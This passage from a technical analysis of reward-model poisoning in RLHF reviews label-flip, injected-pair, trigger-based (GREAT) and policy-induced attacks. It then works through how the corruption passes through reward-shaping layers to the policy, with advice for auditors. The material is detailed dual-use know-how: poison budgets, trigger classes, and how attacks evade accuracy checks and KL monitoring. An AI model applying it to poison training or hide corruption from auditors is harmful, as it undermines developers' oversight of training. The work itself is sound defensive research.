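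The team also built a version with a trigger by flipping labels only on questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 70.15% of these questions and on 54.37% of the others. Two equally wordy models would each write the longer answer about half the time, so the poisoning had only a small effect on questions without the trigger.

Label flips can also be concentrated on one topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a training platform whose operator secretly works against the user. The user uploads preference data to make a model less hateful. The platform uses a classifier to find the comparisons that involve hate speech, then flips some or all of their labels. A quarter of the dataset's 6,192 comparisons involved hate speech, so the attacks flipped between 6% and 25% of all labels.

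| Share of on-topic labels flipped | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Reversing every on-topic label lowered the GPT-2 reward model's overall accuracy by only 3.3 points. On a separate set of texts related to hate speech, the poisoned reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones, so the corruption was larger on the target topic than the drop in overall accuracy suggests.

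Entezami and Naseh then trained three GPT-2 models, with 117 to 762 million parameters, using PPO for one epoch, and scored their responses with the clean reward model. The scores generally shifted down, most clearly when the platform had flipped all the on-topic labels, but the pattern differed between models. This is evidence that the corruption affects the policy, but the scores don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers, and the models are tiny by current standards.

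A developer who inspects the original dataset will not find changes that the platform makes later. A platform operator could also leave the labels alone and edit the trained reward model's weights, in which case the number of suspicious labels would not limit δ.

### Injected pairs

Attackers who can add their own text can try to promote a particular kind of response. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention one of six targets, among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 false pairs to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, equal to 1% of its size, and 2,000 to part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, equal to 4.6% of that part. A language model wrote the responses to closely resemble the originals.

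| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Prefers the attacker's response to the original winner |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, clean | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF, poisoned | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Stanford, clean | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| Stanford, poisoned | 72.7% | 89.8% |

The HH-RLHF figures are clearer evidence than the Stanford figures, because on the Stanford data even the clean reward model usually gave the attacker's response the higher score. The Stanford data come from Reddit, and perhaps a language model writes more polished text than the average Reddit user.

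Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not change because few of them involve the target. Suppose an attack affects 1% of the pairs in a test set and reverses the reward model's judgements on those pairs, so its accuracy on them falls from 72% to 28%. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.44 points. The accuracy of the poisoned HH-RLHF models varied by about that much between targets, so the test could not detect the attack.

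Baumgärtner and colleagues trained the policy with best-of-N, in which the policy writes 32 responses to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. In most of their experiments, one round was enough to double the frequency of the responses the attacker wanted. But these responses were also in the initial fine-tuning data, making up 5.1% of the Stanford examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples, so the policy had already learned to write them before the reward model began to select them. This matters because a bonus has little effect in practice if the policy never writes a response that earns it. Using separate data for the two stages weakened the attack.

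RankPoison and Best-of-Venom used models far behind current ones, so their percentages should not serve as estimates for a present-day system. Many earlier triggers were also fixed words or phrases that a filter could search for. In the newer *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead used a whole class of prompts as the trigger, violent requests from users who sound angry. They attached varied angry sentences to violent prompts in the training data and reversed the preference labels to favor the harmful response. The attacker does not know the training settings.

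The main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The team also ran PPO with a reward model, which is the relevant case here. The table gives the share of harmful answers when a violent request came with an angry sentence that was not in the training data. The comparison attack used the fixed trigger "SUDO".

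| Policy trained with PPO | Share poisoned | Fixed trigger | GREAT | GREAT, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 42.0% | 57.3% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 46.3% | 69.2% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 43.7% | 65.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 49.4% | 75.4% | 22.3% |

The fixed-trigger column is a useful baseline because those models had learned a different trigger and still answered many angry requests harmfully. On Llama-3.2-3B with 1% poison, GREAT raised the rate of harmful answers about 22 points above that baseline. Increasing the poison to 10% raised the rate by only ten more points.

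DPO was somewhat more vulnerable than PPO. With Gemma-2B, the corresponding rates for GREAT were 61.7% and 76.0% under DPO, compared with 57.3% and 69.2% under PPO. Using a separate reward model, as PPO does, therefore weakened the attack slightly but did not stop it.

These rates measure the finished policy and cannot be used to infer the size of δ. δ is probably close to zero on ordinary prompts and large across a wide range of angry, violent ones. An auditor who tests single suspicious words would miss most of that range.

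### Responses from the model being trained

All these attacks involve someone falsifying data, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how a reward model can be corrupted even when every label is honest. A preference label records which response is better but not why. If a model's biased responses are also its best ones, annotators will prefer them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the bias too.

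To test this, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good response mentioning "AI" or a poor response without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. "AI" appeared only in the winning response in 41.21% of pairs, and only in the losing response in 0.12%. Human labellers using the same protocol produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

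When two responses had similar content and only one mentioned the keyword "AI", GPT-4.1 ranked the one without it higher in 79.4% of cases. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Its average scores were 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. The difference of 0.61 is a direct estimate of the bonus for the keyword. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a 65% chance of preferring the response with the keyword.

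Before reinforcement learning, 19.4% of the policy's responses contained the keyword. After training with either PPO or DPO, 100% did. The keyword was harmless, but Hahm and colleagues also tested nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a drive for self-preservation. For these they used best-of-N sampling, which selects the one of several responses that the reward model scores highest, without further training. All nine biases became more frequent.

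Two further experiments separate the reward model's part in this from the policy's:

- The team took two ordinary models, in which quality and the keyword were unrelated, and trained them with PPO against reward models fitted to the skewed data. The share of responses with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.
- They also kept the manipulated policy and replaced the reward model with four independent ones, all of which preferred text without the keyword when content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still increased the bias, because the responses with the keyword were better in other ways.

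The corrupted reward model had a much smaller effect alone than when combined with the manipulated policy, although the base models also differed. With the independent reward models, δ is zero. If the designers object to the bias, the score's lack of a penalty for it is part of the honest error e. Comparing such a reward model with a clean copy would reveal nothing, so the auditor also has to examine the policy's responses.

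When skewed pairs made up only 5% of a mix with the original HH-RLHF comparisons, they increased the bias under best-of-N sampling about as much as the fully skewed dataset did. The bias also increased when the biased responses were only slightly better in quality. In that case, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. Their share did not rise when they were no better.

With reward models designed to resist such shortcuts, lower bias came with lower quality. InfoRM and RRM kept the bias rate under PPO to at most 59% and 67%, respectively, but the policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the win rate exceeded 90% but the bias rate reached 100%. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and leave open whether it arises in normal training.

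### What one flipped label does

The experiments give effects for particular budgets. Yang and colleagues provide an exact result for a single flip. The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(h), where h is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label. If h is 2, the correct label pushes the gap wider with a weight of 0.12. The flipped label pushes it narrower with a weight of 0.88. These weights sum to 1 for any h, so flipping the label changes the gradient of the loss by exactly

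∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

where y₁ is the response that originally won and the gradients are with respect to the reward model's parameters.

For a linear reward model, this shift is constant. Such a model computes r(x, y) = w · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a fixed list of features and w is a list of weights. For instance, a developer might freeze a language model and train only a final scoring layer. The gradient of the score is then ψ, so before training begins, an auditor can calculate how every possible flip would change the gradient. If the whole network trains, the formula still holds at each step, but the shift changes as the parameters change.

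In the linear case, the result leads to a limit on δ. Suppose every feature vector has a length of at most 1. One flip shifts the gradient by at most 2, and K flips by at most 2K. If the loss, summed over all comparisons, has a curvature of at least m in every direction, the weights move by at most 2K/m, and so does every score:

‖δ‖ ≤ 2K/m

With m = 1,000, an attacker would need at least 250 flips to move any score by 0.5. This limit is derived for reward models. Yang and colleagues use the same curvature argument for DPO to show that a policy trained on poisoned labels ends up close to the attacker's target.

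The curvature also helps explain how a few false labels can cause large, concentrated corruption. Each comparison adds curvature only in the direction in which its two responses differ. A feature that varies in few comparisons, such as praise for one brand, therefore has little curvature, and a few false labels can change its weight a lot. Length varies in almost every comparison, so an attacker who wants longer answers has to outweigh far more honest labels.

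The number of flips can also be a misleading measure of corruption, because different sets of flips can produce the same reward model. Suppose two comparisons have identical feature differences, and an attacker lowers the probability that the original winner wins by 0.3 in one and raises it by 0.1 in the other. Lowering it by 0.2 in just one comparison has the same effect with half the total change. Kusaka and colleagues treat finding the smallest change as an optimisation problem, and show that an attacker can reduce the total change most when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. They also derive which reward models an untrusted annotator with k labels might be able to produce. This set can be much larger than a count of k changes suggests. Their theory assumes continuous label probabilities and unlimited data, so it is an approximation for a real dataset.

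None of this determines the final policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In the form of DPO they analyse, the policy's own parameters are fitted to the labels, and the loss has a single minimum. In RLHF, the poisoned reward model is used in a separate stage of training, whose result may depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty, the kinds of policy the network can represent, and a loss with many local minima. The random flips in the RankPoison experiment showed how loosely the reward model's corruption can be connected to the final policy.

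An auditor therefore needs a measure of the corruption that suits the route, and should not rely on the reward model's overall accuracy.

| Route | Likely shape of δ | What the auditor must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Broad and small, unless the flips share a topic or trigger | The number of labels from untrusted annotators, and the largest score change that many flips could cause |
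| Injected pairs | Near zero on ordinary text, large on one kind of prompt or response | The score gap between responses that differ only in the suspected content, with and without possible triggers, and how often the reference policy writes such content |
| Training platform | Concentrated on the operator's topic, with no limit from the label count | The score differences between the delivered reward model and one trained independently on the original data |
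| Altered weights | Any shape | The range of score differences from a trusted copy, prompt by prompt |
| Responses from the model being trained | A bonus for a trait that accompanies quality, or zero if the reward model comes from elsewhere | The link between the trait and quality in the policy's responses, and the score gap for the trait at equal quality |

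## Trace the corruption through the shaping layer

In a pipeline with reward shaping, a shaping layer transforms the base reward model's score before the policy trains on it. Depending on the layer, a corruption can reach the policy unchanged, shrink to almost nothing or grow several hundred times larger. The published formulas are enough to calculate the effect for three kinds of layer: a learned term added to the score, a sigmoid that bounds it, and a threshold that turns it into one of two values. The results are derived, not measured, and assume training reaches the optimum of its objective.

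### A learned term added to the score

Before reinforcement learning begins, Chu fits the shaping term Φ to pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one. The main part of the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the shaped reward:

task loss = −log σ(R̂(x, y⁺) − R̂(x, y⁻)), where R̂ = R_base + αΦ

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The base reward model stays fixed at this stage, so Φ has to account for any difference between the preferences the base scores predict and those in the labels.

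Suppose Φ could take any form, and there were enough labels to show how often people prefer each response. Let δ_L be the corruption in the labels, δ_F the corruption in the base reward during the fitting of Φ, and δ_D the corruption in the base reward during policy training. The task loss is lowest when the shaped reward matches the labels, which requires

αΦ = (R* + δ_L) − (R* + e + δ_F) = δ_L − e − δ_F

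apart from a constant for each prompt. Chu then freezes Φ and adds it to the base reward during policy training, which is R* + e + δ_D. The policy therefore trains on

R* + δ_L − δ_F + δ_D

The table applies this formula to an attacker who uses the same δ wherever they interfere.

| Attack on the base reward | Labels for fitting Φ | Reward the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fitting of Φ | Clean | R* |
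| Before the fitting of Φ | Poisoned | R* + δ |
| After the fitting of Φ | Clean | R* + δ |
| After the fitting of Φ | Poisoned | R* + 2δ |

These results are for an unconstrained Φ. A policy-invariant Φ can only add a constant for each prompt, so the policy trains on R* + e + δ in all four cases.

#### Clean labels and a base reward that is already poisoned

This is the only case in which shaping could remove the attack, but doing so would violate policy invariance. Suppose a good response should score 1 higher than a bad one, and the attacker adds 2 to the bad one's score. The bad response now leads by 1 under the base reward, although 73% of labellers still prefer the good one. To restore the true gap, αΦ must favour the good response by 2, which changes the ranking, and a policy-invariant term cannot do that. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), an earlier method that Chu cites,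 states the 1999 theorem as a necessary and sufficient condition, so no other form of shaping would both guarantee policy invariance and undo the attack.

Chu's full loss is a compromise, because it adds the conservation loss with a weight of 0.1. Suppose this loss measured the distance from true policy invariance, and leave out the entropy part of the objective. If Φ is +u for the good response and −u for the bad one, the conservation loss is u² and the shaped gap is −1 + 0.6u. The total loss is lowest when

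u = 3 · [0.731 − σ(−1 + 0.6u)]

which gives u = 0.99. The shaped gap is then −0.40, so Φ has removed about 30% of the attack and the bad response still ranks first. The closer Φ comes to policy invariance, the less of the attack it can repair.

A developer who wants the repair could drop the constraint. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) does this in robotics, where it adds a learned correction to a given prior reward and fits the sum with the Bradley–Terry loss. The paper assumes that the true reward is probably close to the given one, and derives a penalty on large corrections from that assumption. In practice, it uses a tanh function to keep the correction small. If the correction has to lie between −k and k, it can change the gap between two responses by at most 2k, so it can't fully remove a larger false gap created by an attack. A small k makes sense when the base reward is trusted, but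 it also limits how much of an attacker's corruption the correction can undo.

Clean labels have limits even without such a constraint. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry loss captures only the relative order of responses, so a reward can minimise it and still be far from the true reward. For example, if every labeller prefers the good response, widening the reward gap always lowers the loss, and the labels do not determine how large the gap should be. Clean labels might then restore the right order but not the right gaps, which also affect the policy when there is a KL penalty.

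The labels must also cover the attacked text. If the base reward adds 5 to responses that contain a trigger phrase and the phrase appears in none of the comparisons, the task loss contains no information about it. Even with suitable comparisons, Chu's network may not be able to cancel such an abrupt bonus, because Chu limits how quickly the network's output, Φ, can change with the embeddings. For two inputs a distance d apart, Φ can differ by at most L · d, where L is the limit. With α = 0.3, cancelling a bonus of 5 requires a difference of 16.7 in Φ. A short trigger may move the embedding too little for the limit to allow that difference.

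#### Poisoned labels

Chu says the method needs no additional human labels, which suggests that the base reward model and Φ learn from the same preference data. A poisoned dataset would then corrupt both. If the base reward model has fully learned the false preferences, its rewards already match the labels, so Φ has nothing to correct.

The result is worse if the base reward model has only partly learned the poison. Suppose the labels imply a bonus of 2 for praising a brand, but the base reward model gives a bonus of only 1. The task loss pushes αΦ to supply the other 1, so the policy trains on the attacker's full bonus instead of the half it would have received without shaping. Chu presents this as an advantage because the task loss increases reward differences where the base model is uncertain, but it is an advantage only if the labels haven't been poisoned.

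Poisoned labels are less dangerous when the shaping term is truly policy-invariant. Müller and Kudenko note that policy invariance also holds when the potential changes during training, so an attacker who kept altering the potential still could not change the optimal policy, as long as the potential was zero at the end of every episode.

#### A base reward poisoned after the fitting

Φ cannot correct for an attack that comes after its parameters are frozen. This case is plausible because Chu suggests reusing Φ across several RLHF runs to spread out the compute needed to fit it, about two GPU-hours. If a developer reuses Φ with a newer base reward model, Φ won't correct for anything an attacker has done to that model.

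If an attacker also poisoned the labels for Φ, the two corruptions add together. Suppose the attacker inserts false comparisons into a public dataset that the developer uses for Φ, and later supplies an altered base reward model with the same bias. Φ has learned a bonus of δ that the original base reward lacked, and the altered model adds δ again. A developer who checks only the base reward model would find half of the corruption.

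#### What Chu's safeguards do

The frozen encoder keeps Φ from drifting during training but does not stop poisoning. Corruption in R_base bypasses the embeddings, and corruption from poisoned labels is in the shaping network's weights, where freezing preserves it for the whole run.

Another part of the training objective rewards high entropy, meaning a wide spread of shaped rewards within a batch. Chu argues that this cannot raise one response's reward without adjusting others, and that the conservation loss keeps the adjustments harmless. But entropy depends only on the set of values, so it stays the same if a good and a bad response swap rewards. This part of the objective can therefore widen the gap between two responses whether or not the better one has the higher reward.

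Chu also says the task loss keeps the base reward's quality ordering, but according to its formula, the loss follows the labels and departs from that ordering wherever the labels disagree with it. When the base reward is poisoned and the labels are clean, this departure is the only part of the objective that counteracts the attack, and the conservation loss opposes it.

### A bounded score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, transform the score instead of adding to it. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each response with one or more responses from the reference policy to the same prompt:

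r_PAR = (1/M) · Σₘ σ(r − r_ref,ₘ)

Here r is the base reward model's score for the new response, and r_ref,ₘ is its score for the m-th of M reference responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new response to that reference response. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The method follows two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because very high scores tend to be unreliable and make it hard for PPO's critic to predict returns. The reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off. A sigmoid is steepest at zero, and training starts there because the policy is initially identical to the reference policy.

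Fu and colleagues tested the principles on Gemma2-2B with a reward model that was right on about 70% of test pairs. Without shaping, PPO kept increasing the score, but response quality collapsed once the score passed about 6. One policy trained this way wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace. Lowering the ceiling on the reward or raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the problem. A sigmoid without PAR's comparison to a reference response did worse than PAR.

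The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward for PPO | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR kept the policy good for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training, but it did not improve the best policy. Fu and colleagues say that reward hacking would return in a long enough run. The reward model's errors in this experiment were unintentional and appeared at extreme scores, but an attacker's changes need not be extreme.

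#### Outliers shrink but rankings survive

PAR gives a reward of 0.5 to a response that scores the same as the reference response. If an attacker adds 5 to that score, the reward rises to 0.993, and if the attacker adds 50, it rises to almost exactly 1. The extra 45 points add less than 0.01 to the reward, so a bound is effective against an attacker who relies on a few enormous scores.

But a sigmoid preserves order, and so does a sum of sigmoids. If a bad response has a higher corrupted score than a good one, its PAR reward is higher too, whatever the reference responses are. In the earlier example, the attack left responses A, B and C with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. With a single reference score of 0.5, their PAR rewards are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55, so C, the worst response, still ranks first.

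The gap between C and A has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05, but this offers little protection if the KL coefficient β is small. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005. At the optimum for that value, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of C against A by about 21,000.

Group normalisation would remove even the shrinkage. Under GRPO, the corrupted scores give A, B and C advantages of 0, −1.22 and +1.22, and their PAR rewards give the same advantages to two decimal places. Fu and colleagues prove that linear transformations, such as rescaling by the minimum and maximum, leave GRPO's advantages exactly unchanged, so they do not reduce the effect of corruption.

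Bounding helps GRPO when one score is extreme. Suppose the reference score is 0 and a group has four responses that score 0, three that score 1, and one poisoned response that scores 50.

| Response | Advantage from base scores | Advantage from PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | −0.40 | −0.88 |
| Score 1 | −0.34 | +0.48 |
| Poisoned, score 50 | +2.64 | +2.06 |

Without PAR, the outlier makes the honest responses almost indistinguishable. PAR lets the policy learn that a score of 1 is better than a score of 0, but the poisoned response still gets the largest advantage.

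#### Corruption of the reference score

PAR also depends on the scores of the reference responses, which come from the same reward model. Suppose the attacker adds 5 to the score of any response that praises a brand, and PAR uses one reference response. The table compares a reference response that doesn't praise the brand, with a score of 0, to one that does, with a score of 5.

| New response | Base score | PAR, honest reference | PAR, reference praises the brand |
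|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Better | 1 | 0.731 | 0.018 |
| Ordinary, praises the brand | 5 | 0.993 | 0.500 |

In the base scores, praising the brand adds five times as much as the improvement in quality. PAR lowers this ratio to 2.1 with an honest reference but raises it to 44 with a poisoned one. The poisoned reference puts honest responses on the flat lower end of the sigmoid, where differences in quality barely change the shaped reward.

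Averaging over more reference responses reduces this risk. If one of ten responses praises the brand, the ratio is 2.4. Fu and colleagues use ten by default but report that one works about as well. They tested this with an ordinary reward model, so a developer who suspects poisoning has a reason to keep all ten.

#### Limits of the supporting evidence

Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probabilities matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to 0.8. A response reaches 0.8 when its score exceeds the reference score by 1.39, so an attacker can stay below that point with a smaller increase. For example, adding 1 to the score of a response that equals the reference raises its PAR reward to 0.73, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

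Two theorems about variance support PAR, but neither protects against corruption. The first bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)² for γ below 1. Fu and colleagues trained with γ = 1, where it gives no finite bound. The second concerns a labeller who votes for the new response with probability σ(r − r_ref). Among all rewards with the same average as that vote, the probability itself gives the policy gradient the least variance. This theorem assumes that the reward model's probability is the correct target, so when r is corrupted, PAR gives a low-variance estimate of the corrupted preference.

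It also matters whether the reward has a lower bound. The 2025 conference abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* recommends only an upper bound, and the log-sigmoid reward in the comparison has no lower bound. If an attacker subtracts 10 from the score of a good response that had matched its reference, the log-sigmoid reward falls by 9.3, while the PAR reward falls by 0.5. An upper bound alone therefore leaves a developer exposed to attacks that lower the scores of good responses, such as poisoning the reward model to penalise any criticism of a company.

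### A thresholded score

Wang and colleagues replace each score with 0 or B. They call this method Stackelberg reward shaping, after a type of game in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds. The leader is the reward provider, who wants to maximise the user's expected utility. The follower is the language model, which maximises whatever reward it gets minus the KL penalty.

The two-valued reward follows from a short calculation. If the provider slightly raises the reward of response yᵢ, the user's expected utility changes at the rate

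(1/β) · π(yᵢ | x) · [r_U(x, yᵢ) − E_π r_U]

where r_U is the user's utility and E_π r_U is its average under the current policy. The rate is positive for every response that is better than the policy's average and negative for every response that is worse. A provider who can choose rewards between 0 and B should therefore give B to all the better ones and 0 to all the worse ones.

The threshold has to equal the average utility of the policy it produces. Wang and colleagues prove that exactly one value satisfies this condition and find it by bisection, using responses sampled from the reference policy. In practice, r_U is the learned reward model, so an attacker who changes it changes both the scores and the threshold. Wang and colleagues assume a benign user and carefully curated preference data, and warn that a reward model with malicious preferences could produce a misaligned policy.

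#### The two-response example under attack

In the political example, the reference policy gives the left-leaning response a probability of 0.9 and the other response 0.1. With β = 1 and B = 3, the threshold is 1.69, so the method produces the rewards of 0 and 3 that raised the user's expected utility from 1.23 to 1.69.

An attacker now raises only the left-leaning response's score. The table gives the expected true utility, with that response's true utility still counted as 1. The soft threshold is a smoother variant of the method.

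| Amount added | Unshaped | Hard threshold | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.11 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The attack adds 0.9 to the left-leaning response's score, bringing it to 1.9. The threshold also rises, to 1.97, so the response still gets 0 and the policy doesn't change. Without shaping, the same attack removes more than half of the 0.23 by which the user's utility exceeds its minimum of 1.

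With 1.01 added, the left-leaning response scores 2.01 and the neutral one 2. The threshold now lies between them, so shaping gives the left-leaning response 3 and the neutral one 0, which turns a false lead of 0.01 into a lead of 3. The neutral response's probability falls to 0.6%, and the user is worse off than with the reference policy, which gives an expected utility of 1.10.

The hard threshold keeps the direction of a lead but discards its size. It therefore blocks an attack that leaves every response on its original side of the threshold, but an attack that pushes a bad response just across has its full effect. In this example, the threshold protects the user against additions of less than 1, increases the damage from additions between 1 and 4, and slightly limits the damage from larger ones. The change comes at 4 because the false lead in the base scores is then 3, which equals B.

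The contrast depends on β. If β were 0.05, ordinary training would already bring the utility close to 2 without an attack and to 1.08 when the attack adds 1.01, so the threshold would make less difference. Wang and colleagues used β values of about 0.67 and 2 in their experiments, so the example's value of 1 is realistic for their setting.

#### Moving the threshold instead of the response

With more than two responses, an attacker can also harm a good response without changing its score. Suppose a poor response has true utility 1 and reference probability 0.50, a good one has utility 2 and probability 0.49, and a nonsensical one has utility 0 and probability 0.01. The attacker raises only the nonsensical response's score, while β stays at 1 and B at 3.

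| Score of the nonsense | True utility, unshaped | True utility, hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

At a score of 4, both the good response and the nonsense are above the threshold, but the nonsense is so rare that the policy produces it only 2% of the time. At a score of 5, the threshold rises to 2.09 and the good response drops below it, so its reward falls from 3 to 0 and its probability from 93% to 41%. The probability of the nonsense rises only to 17%, so most of the change comes from the good response losing its reward.

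This effect would be intermittent in practice. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from a set of ten sampled responses, and a response with a probability of 1% appears in only about one in ten such sets. An auditor who recalculates the threshold once for each prompt could easily miss the effect.

#### The soft threshold and the cap on B

Wang and colleagues call the hard threshold "overly sensitive" because a small change near the threshold can flip the reward. They recommend the soft version:

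reward = B · σ(κ · (r_U − m))

where m is the threshold and κ sets how sharp the transition is. The table above uses κ = 2. There is no longer a sudden drop at an addition of 1, but most of the benefit has gone too. The soft threshold does slightly better than no shaping on clean scores, and about the same at 0.9 and 1.01.

The slope of this function is at most Bκ/4, so it can enlarge a gap by no more than that factor. With the settings Wang and colleagues report for their main experiments, this limit is between 3 and 7.5. The function enlarges real and false gaps near the threshold by similar amounts and shrinks both far from it. In their tests, a sharper transition kept improving the score when B was small but eventually lowered it when B was large.

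Their code also caps B for each prompt, at the difference between the highest and lowest sampled scores in one of the two decoding methods they tested and at 1.5 times that difference in the other. In the two-response example, the stricter cap would reduce B to 0.01 after an addition of 1.01, so the hard threshold would reproduce the base gap exactly. The results would then be 1.23, 1.11 and 1.10, as without shaping. The cap thus removes both the protection and the magnification, but a single very bad response among the samples would widen the range and restore both.

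The code also departs from the theory in calculating the threshold, because Wang and colleagues clip the factor exp(B/β) at 2 for numerical stability. With B = 15 and 1/β = 0.5, the unclipped factor would be about 1,800. Clipping it moves the threshold closer to the plain average of the sampled scores. More middling responses then count as good, and a smaller corruption can lift a poor one over the threshold. An auditor therefore has to trace δ through the code rather than rely on the theory.

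#### Evidence from reward models that disagree

Wang and colleagues tested shaping with random noise and with separate reward models for guidance and scoring, but they did not test a poisoned reward model. The second test, in which one reward model guided the language model and another scored the result, shows what happens when the guiding reward is wrong by the scoring model's standard. Shaping raised the scoring model's average score for the results in all three combinations.

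The improvement was smaller where the reward models disagreed more. UltraRM and Skywork-Llama ordered 31.0% of response pairs differently, and shaping raised the score from −0.97 to −0.66. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs, and the score rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. Wang and colleagues suggest that the greater disagreement explains the smaller improvement, but the evidence is weak because the two comparisons also used different decoding methods and scoring models. Disagreement between independently trained models is also spread over many kinds of response, whereas an attacker can choose the responses closest to the threshold.

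#### A bound on divergence

Since the reward lies between 0 and B, the optimal policy gives any response at most exp(B/β) times its probability under the reference policy, so the KL divergence between the two is at most B/β. For token-by-token decoding, Wang and colleagues prove a limit of TB/β, where T is the maximum number of tokens. With B = 15 and 1/β = 0.5, this limit is 960 for a response of 128 tokens, which hardly restricts the policy.

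Even a tight limit on KL divergence would not limit the harm. In the two-response example, the limit is 3, and training on clean scores moves the policy towards the neutral response, with a divergence of 1.00. After the attacker adds 1.01, the divergence is only 0.08, because the attack pushes the policy towards a response that the reference policy already favoured. An auditor who monitors only KL divergence would therefore see the poisoned run as the safer one.

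## Estimate how far the policy moves

Corruption in the shaped reward affects users only through the policy's responses. The same change in reward can leave those responses almost as they were or replace them entirely, depending on how close the competing scores are, how strong the KL penalty is, and whether the algorithm rescales the rewards. From here on, δ is the corruption in the shaped reward, after any shrinking or magnifying by the shaping layer.

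### Small changes and tied scores

A change in reward affects how much an optimal policy can earn and also what that policy does. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that the effect on earnings is always limited. If no reward changes by more than ‖δ‖, the optimal value of any action changes by at most

‖δ‖ / (1 − γ)

Xu's formula divides by 1 − γ because corruption can change the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. A reward model usually scores a response only once, at the end. In that case, the value changes by at most ‖δ‖, even with γ = 1, where Xu's formula gives no finite limit.

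Even a tiny change in reward can completely change how an optimal policy behaves. Suppose two responses both score 1.00 and all others score less. Any policy that chooses only between these two is optimal. If an attacker adds 0.000001 to the second response's score, the only optimal policy is to choose that response every time. A policy that always chose the first response must then change completely to stay optimal. Xu proves that such a jump is possible wherever actions tie, however small the change in reward. If a policy divides its choices evenly among ten tied actions, breaking the tie in favour of one moves 90% of the policy's probability to that action.

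Ties and near-ties are common in language because many wordings are equally good. Xu notes that rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one make ties even more common. When the best response has a clear lead, a small corruption doesn't change which response scores highest. If the lead is 0.4, an attacker has to move at least one score by 0.2 or more to erase that lead.

These jumps can greatly reduce the true reward, even though a corruption of 0.000001 adds only 0.000002 to the loss bound derived earlier. The bound also includes the reward model's error without an attack, which can give responses of very different quality nearly equal scores. Suppose response A has a true reward of 1.0 and response B has 0.2, but the reward model scores A correctly and gives B 0.99. Without an attack, the optimal policy chooses A. If an attacker adds 0.02 to B's score, the optimal policy chooses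 B, and the true reward falls by 0.8. An auditor should therefore look for bad responses that already score almost as well as good ones.

Xu also tested how sensitive a real model is to its rewards. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter policy with three reward models, for safety, human values and general prompts, then repeated the training with a slightly modified safety reward model. Results on safety and human-value benchmarks changed considerably. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Xu doesn't report how much the modification changed the rewards. A third policy, trained with the original reward models but without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed considerably from the first.

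The jumps disappear if the objective rewards randomness. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading choices over several actions, weighted by a temperature τ. Xu proves that the optimal policy is then unique and that a change in reward moves at most

‖δ‖ / [2τ(1 − γ)]

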